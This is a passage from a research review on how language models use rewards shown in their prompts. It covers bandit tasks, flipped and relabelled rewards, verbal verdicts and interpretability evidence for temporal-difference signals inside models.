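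A second network was trained only on histories of expert play and did badly even on the familiar kind of bandit. Experts press the correct button over and over, so the network can predict the next press by copying the last one, and the rewards add almost no information. Schmied and colleagues also suspect that frequency bias comes from learning to predict recorded behaviour.

Ordinary pretraining text probably resembles the expert data more than the learning histories. Most published programs and essays are finished work, and they rarely come with earlier failed drafts and a score for each. This might explain why off-the-shelf models would make little use of rewards, but it doesn't prove that they do, because text contains some records of trial and error and later stages of training may add more.

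Suitable training can make models better at bandits. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on bandits by reinforcement learning, which reduced how often it chose the most frequent button from 70% to 35% in prompts with up to ten repetitions. With more repetitions, the bias remained high. When they instead trained it on 32,000 games played by UCB, its regret was about as low as UCB's. This approach is harder to extend to complicated tasks, partly because the network needs very long histories in its context, as *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) points out.

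### When the options mean something

Success with arbitrary options shows that a model can read a reward, connect it with the right choice and act on it, but not whether it still does so when the options' names suggest which one is best. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested this with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. The arms' names were either random strings or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The words matched the payoffs in one condition, and in another the experimenters swapped "Highest" and "Lowest". The prompt gave the average payoff of each arm, so the models didn't have to calculate the averages.

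The table shows regret in the games without noise, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm, 1 means always choosing the worst, and random choice scores 0.5. UCB scored 0.15.

| Model | Random strings | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Swapping the names is the same as keeping the correct names and flipping the rewards on a 0 to 100 scale, since either way "Highest" gives a reward of 25 and "Lowest" gives 75. The last two columns are therefore a flipped-reward test. Qwen did about as well as UCB when the names were random strings. When the rewards contradicted the names, Qwen mostly followed the names, while Gemini largely followed the rewards.

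Austin and colleagues conclude that behaviour with random strings tends to match UCB. That isn't true of OLMo, whose regret was 0.47 in the farming and clothing versions of the game, hardly better than random choice.

Misleading names do harm mainly by discouraging exploration. A model that presses "Highest" and gets 25 has no evidence against the name until it tries another arm. When Austin and colleagues made all the payoffs negative, the models explored much more and relied less on the names, presumably because a negative payoff looks bad without any comparison. The programming prompts, by contrast, often contained high and low scores side by side, and a false score could visibly contradict the code.

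A model's assessment of a program can influence its choices as an arm's name does. If the assessment is correct, the model does well immediately, and the reward can help little. Qwen's regret was already 0.00 with correct names, so the payoffs could not improve it. If the assessment is wrong, the model may never try the alternative that would reveal the error. In both cases, changing the rewards could have little effect, even on a model that tracks them well when it has no prior information about the options.

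Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB on random strings, but in Kwon and colleagues' fixed-memory experiment, true rewards were strictly best for the same model on only 4 of 60 programming problems. Frequent ties may partly explain the low number. The prompts also differed, since the bandit prompts gave averages and the programming prompts asked only for code. Still, good performance on bandits doesn't guarantee a visible effect of rewards in programming.

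Knowledge of language can also help. In a simulated film-recommendation task, Berdica and colleagues found that when rewards depended on features of the text, their best method with a language model had a total regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for the simple algorithm LinUCB. When the reward was a linear function of numbers, LinUCB did better than the language models.

In programming and writing, a low reward also gives the model less guidance about what to try next. In a two-button game, a low reward for one button suggests trying the other, but a program's score of 0.2 doesn't show what to try instead, and neither does the verdict "wrong" when there are 77 categories. An experiment could separate this difficulty from the influence of the model's own opinions by having it choose one of its five earlier programs instead of writing a new one. If it chose the program with the highest score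 even when the scores were false, the weak effect of rewards in programming would be due more to the difficulty of writing something better. If it kept choosing the best code whatever the scores, the weak effect would more likely be due to the model trusting its own judgement.

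## Numbers, verbal verdicts and reversed meanings

If flipped rewards change what a model does, the model may have understood that a score of 0.2 means a bad program, or it may favour attempts with large numbers beside them. Ordinary flipping can't separate these explanations, because the prompt always describes high numbers as good. To separate them, an experimenter also has to change what the prompt says the numbers mean.

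### Flipping the values and the rule

Take three programs, A, B and C, that pass 20%, 50% and 100% of their tests. Flipping their rewards gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.0, which are also the shares of tests that each program failed. So the flipped numbers become true again if the prompt calls them failure rates. This gives four prompts, and the last three columns show which program each kind of model would copy:

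| Numbers for A, B, C | The prompt calls them | Accurate? | Model that follows the rule | Model that favours large numbers | Model that judges the code itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | Share of tests passed | Yes | C | C | C |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.0 | Share of tests passed | No | A | A | C |
| 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | Share of tests failed | No | A | C | C |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.0 | Share of tests failed | Yes | C | A | C |

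The usual flipping experiment compares only the first two rows, where following the rule and favouring large numbers lead to the same choices. The last row contains the same information as the first, so a model that follows the rule should copy C and score 1.0, whereas one that favours large numbers should copy A and score 0.2, as it does with ordinary flipped rewards.

Real models may do some of each. Let $Y$ be the average score in a condition, with T or F for true or flipped numbers and H or L for "high is good" or "low is good". The effects of the numbers' size ($N$) and of the rule ($R$) are then

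$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{TH} - Y_{FH}) + (Y_{TL} - Y_{FL})\big],$$

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{TH} - Y_{FH}) - (Y_{TL} - Y_{FL})\big].$$

Suppose a model scores 60 with true numbers and 50 with flipped ones when high is good, and 54 and 56 when low is good. Then $N$ is 4 and $R$ is 6. Their sum is the 10-point drop that an ordinary flipping experiment would show, so only part of that drop comes from understanding the reward. If the "low is good" wording lowers both scores in that condition equally because it is unfamiliar, $N$ and $R$ stay the same.

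Kwon and colleagues' programming prompt would need little rewriting for this test because it introduces the numbers as "unit test success rates". Their ScienceWorld prompt also tells the model to avoid low-return behaviour and imitate higher-return behaviour, so both instructions would have to change. In a long memory, writing "tests failed" beside every number would be safer, in case the model fails to apply a rule stated only once at the top.

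The same method would help interpret the zero-reward experiments. A row of zeros means that every program failed if the numbers are described as success rates, but that every program was perfect if they are described as failure rates. If the model's scores drop only under the first description, the model is responding to being told that every program failed. If they drop equally under both, the cause is more likely the zeros themselves or the fact that the numbers are all the same.

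There may be no published version of this test. A limited search found no experiments that presented a reward as a cost, a loss or a score where lower is better and varied that description independently of the values. The search didn't cover meaningless symbols or changes of scale, so experiments on those may exist.

### Words instead of numbers

Kwon and colleagues tried replacing the numbers with words. They divided the reward range into four equal parts and labeled them "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". On ScienceWorld, true words worked about as well as true numbers. Flipped words did worse than true ones, although flipping the numbers had made no detectable difference. They suggest that better wording could help models read rewards more effectively.

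The words contain less information than the numbers, because four categories convey at most two bits per attempt and very different scores can get the same word. If flipping the words really did more harm than flipping the numbers, the likely reason is that the model interpreted the words more easily or gave them more weight.

But the evidence for extra harm is weak. Kwon and colleagues call the drop significant but show it only in a plot, without reporting its size or a statistical test. Their confidence intervals for the numerical rewards on ScienceWorld extend about 8.6 points on either side of the estimate, so a visible gap between two curves could be due to chance.

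On programming problems, the words seemed to have less influence than the numbers. In the replay experiment, true numbers reduced the log-probability effect of having the worst attempt in memory from 0.416 to 0.360, while true words reduced it only to 0.404, a reduction about a fifth as large. For the best attempt, the effect should rise if the model learns from reward. True numbers raised it slightly, from 0.162 to 0.173, but true words lowered it to 0.151. About 32% of outputs matched an attempt in memory when the rewards were words, compared with 30.5% when they were numbers.

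These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things. On ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues compared scores with true and flipped words while the memory grew. On programming problems, they measured replay from a fixed memory and used only true words. A true "failure" might help a model little if it can already recognize the program as bad, while a false "success" beside an episode that went badly wrong might hurt it a lot. That would also explain why true words didn't lead to higher scores than true numbers on ScienceWorld.

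The four categories may also suit one task better than the other. Programs that pass 80% and 100% of their tests are both a "success", so a memory of fairly good programs could show the same word ten times. ScienceWorld scores can range from a large penalty to full marks, so the words can distinguish more there. Also, only the ScienceWorld prompt includes instructions on what to do with good and bad episodes.

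Testing true, flipped and missing rewards on the same programming problems, in both words and numbers, would show which explanation is right. It would also help to know whether using words instead of numbers matters in other settings. Monea and colleagues found that inverting their written verdicts lowered accuracy, but they did not test a numerical version.

Words are harder than numbers to use in the two-by-two test because a word like "failure" already has a meaning. If the prompt defines "failure" as the mark for the best attempts, the model has to override that meaning, and poor results might reflect how hard that is. Meaningless labels, like "foo" and "bar" in earlier experiments, would avoid this problem. The prompt could define "foo" as the mark for good programs in one run and for bad programs in another. A model that switched its preference would have to be using the stated rule,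 since neither label is larger or sounds better than the other.

### The same payoffs, described differently

Rewording a prompt can change a model's choices even when it adds no information. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested this with slot machines that always appeared in the same pairs or groups of three. After each choice, the model received the payoffs of every machine in the group. One prompt listed only the payoffs, and another also stated how they compared, although the model could have computed this from the numbers.

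In the test that followed, the model had to choose between machines from different groups. Suppose machine A pays $20 on average against B's $15, while C pays $35 against D's $40. A was the better machine in its pair and C the worse, but C pays more than A. A player who remembers only which machine was better in its pair will choose A and earn $15 less on average.

Hayes and colleagues ran five such tasks on four models that are now old, including GPT-4. On average, the comparisons raised accuracy within the original groups from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it for the new combinations from 77.1% to 73.4%. They also raised how often the models chose machines that had usually beaten their partners, from 69.8% to 82.9%. So the comparisons made the models rely more on which machine had won and less on how much it paid.

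Hayes and colleagues describe the value that a model assigns to a payoff as a mixture:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the payoff's place within the range of all payoffs so far, and $x_{\text{rel}}$ is its place within the range of the current round. When $\omega$ is 1, only the comparison with the other machines in the round matters. A mixture of the two described the models' choices well.

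If models use the scores of past programs in this relative way, rewards of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 would have the same effect as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying every score by 100 would also make no difference, though Hayes and colleagues didn't test that directly. Payoffs ran from −1 to 1 euro in one of their tasks and from about 8 to 92 dollars in another, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

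The word "reward" may be unhelpful. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a language model to predict payoffs for a simpler algorithm that recommends articles. After 100 rounds, the algorithm had a total regret of 32 without the language model. Asking the model what reward an article would have produced raised this to 35, and asking whether the user would click on it lowered it to 26. According to the paper, the abstract question led to vague, middling predictions. The model predicted rewards instead of learning from them, so these results don't show that "tests passed" would work better than "reward" in a memory of programs, though that would be easy to check.

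### Signals that follow the reward

Researchers can look for traces of a reward in a model's internal activity instead of inferring from its answers how it reads the reward. In the experiment described earlier, Song and colleagues found that attention correlated with randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10 in 597 of the 2,048 heads in Qwen3-32B. To remove the influence of each attempt's text, they subtracted the attention that the attempt received when every reward was 1.

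With 500 observations per head, a correlation of only about 0.09 is statistically significant, even though it explains less than 1% of the variation in attention. The heads that responded were more common in earlier layers, averaging 29.7 of the 64 heads per layer in the first six layers that Song and colleagues analysed, compared with 12.2 in the last six.

The reward affects these heads, but they may be responding to the numeral rather than to what it means, since 10 is larger than 1 and has more digits. Telling the model that 1 is the best score would help separate these two explanations. Heads that respond to quality should then shift their attention to attempts marked 1, while heads that respond to the numeral should behave as before.

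A signal that follows the meaning perfectly might still have no effect on the next attempt. A car's fuel gauge tracks the fuel in the tank, but disconnecting it doesn't stop the engine. Similarly, a correlation shows only that a model represents the reward somewhere. To show that the model uses this representation, researchers have to alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but Song and colleagues didn't alter any heads.

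### What happens when researchers alter the signals

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did carry out such an intervention. They looked for prediction errors, the differences between what a learner expected and what it got. The reward-tracker in the earlier two-button example used the simplest kind, $r - V$. In tasks with several steps, the temporal difference (TD) error also counts the rewards still to come:

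$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The factor $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

In the main task, Llama 3 70B went left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then left or right again to earn points. The first move never earned points. Suppose the model's estimated value is 5 points for going right and 9 for the orange it then reaches. The TD error is $0 + 0.99 \times 9 - 5 = 3.91$, even though the reward for that move is 0. A signal that only copied the latest number in the prompt would not match this error.

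The model usually did much better than chance and often found the best route. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from TD errors, predicted the model's choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards. A rule that repeated the most frequent past choices predicted the model's choices worse than random guessing. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did no better than chance. This is relevant because the open models in Kwon and colleagues' experiments had only 4 to 9 billion parameters.

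Demircan and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activity into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. When they set it to zero, Llama earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. The choices did not become less like Q-learning when they did the same to the feature least correlated with the error. When they held the TD feature at −10, later parts of Llama tracked expected rewards and TD errors less well.

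This is the best evidence in this section that a language model uses a reward in its prompt. The control could be stronger, though, because a feature that hardly correlates with the TD error may also be rarely active, in which case switching it off would do little whatever its function. A fairer comparison would use features about as active as the TD feature.

In a second task, which included reward controls, Llama read the history of a Q-learning agent moving around a grid and predicted its next move. The agent got +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Llama predicted the same moves less well when the rewards were random. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agent was exploring, but it made later predictions worse. Setting four TD-like features to zero also made predictions worse, while doing the same to control features had very little effect.

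Swapping the plus and minus signs did less harm than removing the rewards. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the two-by-two test. With the signs swapped, the goal gives −1 and every other move gives +1, but the agent still heads for the goal, so its behaviour shows that −1 is desirable. Llama could learn this reversed meaning from the history and still use the rewards to predict the next move. The result suggests that it partly did, though Demircan and colleagues show it only as a curve. The task was also to predict another player's moves, which a model can do without pursuing the reward itself.

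TD-like signals also appeared without any rewards. Demircan and colleagues gave Llama a list of words produced by a random walk through a hidden network and found a feature that tracked errors in predicting future locations. Setting this feature to zero lowered Llama's next-word accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%; the best possible accuracy was 25%. Llama may have a general way of learning from prediction errors that it applies to rewards when a task provides them.

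That doesn't mean the model runs Q-learning. Many algorithms that find good actions contain quantities that correlate with expected reward. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer to find rewards in new mazes from a record of earlier exploration. On a grid, it did nearly as well as possible after encountering the reward once, and it took shortcuts that weren't in the record. They found that its internal activity didn't match standard reinforcement learning methods. Instead, the network stored partial calculations alongside its memories and used them to choose where to go. Unlike Llama, it was trained for this purpose, but it shows that a network can learn quickly from reward in a way that textbook algorithms don't describe.

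Models may also have an internal signal that predicts how well they will do, separate from any reward in the prompt. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, identified units whose activity predicted whether a Qwen model would solve a problem. Setting 1% of the units in one layer to zero cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing random units did no harm. Factual recall changed by less than 4 points. In another layer, the same procedure left the model with 1.2% accuracy in mathematics, which could mean that the procedure had broken the model. Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary and warn that the units they identified may partly overlap with units whose activity is unusually large.

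If signals like these also respond to earlier attempts in a prompt, they could help explain how a model picks out the good attempts when the rewards are false or missing. But Xu and colleagues measured these signals only while the model worked on its current answer.
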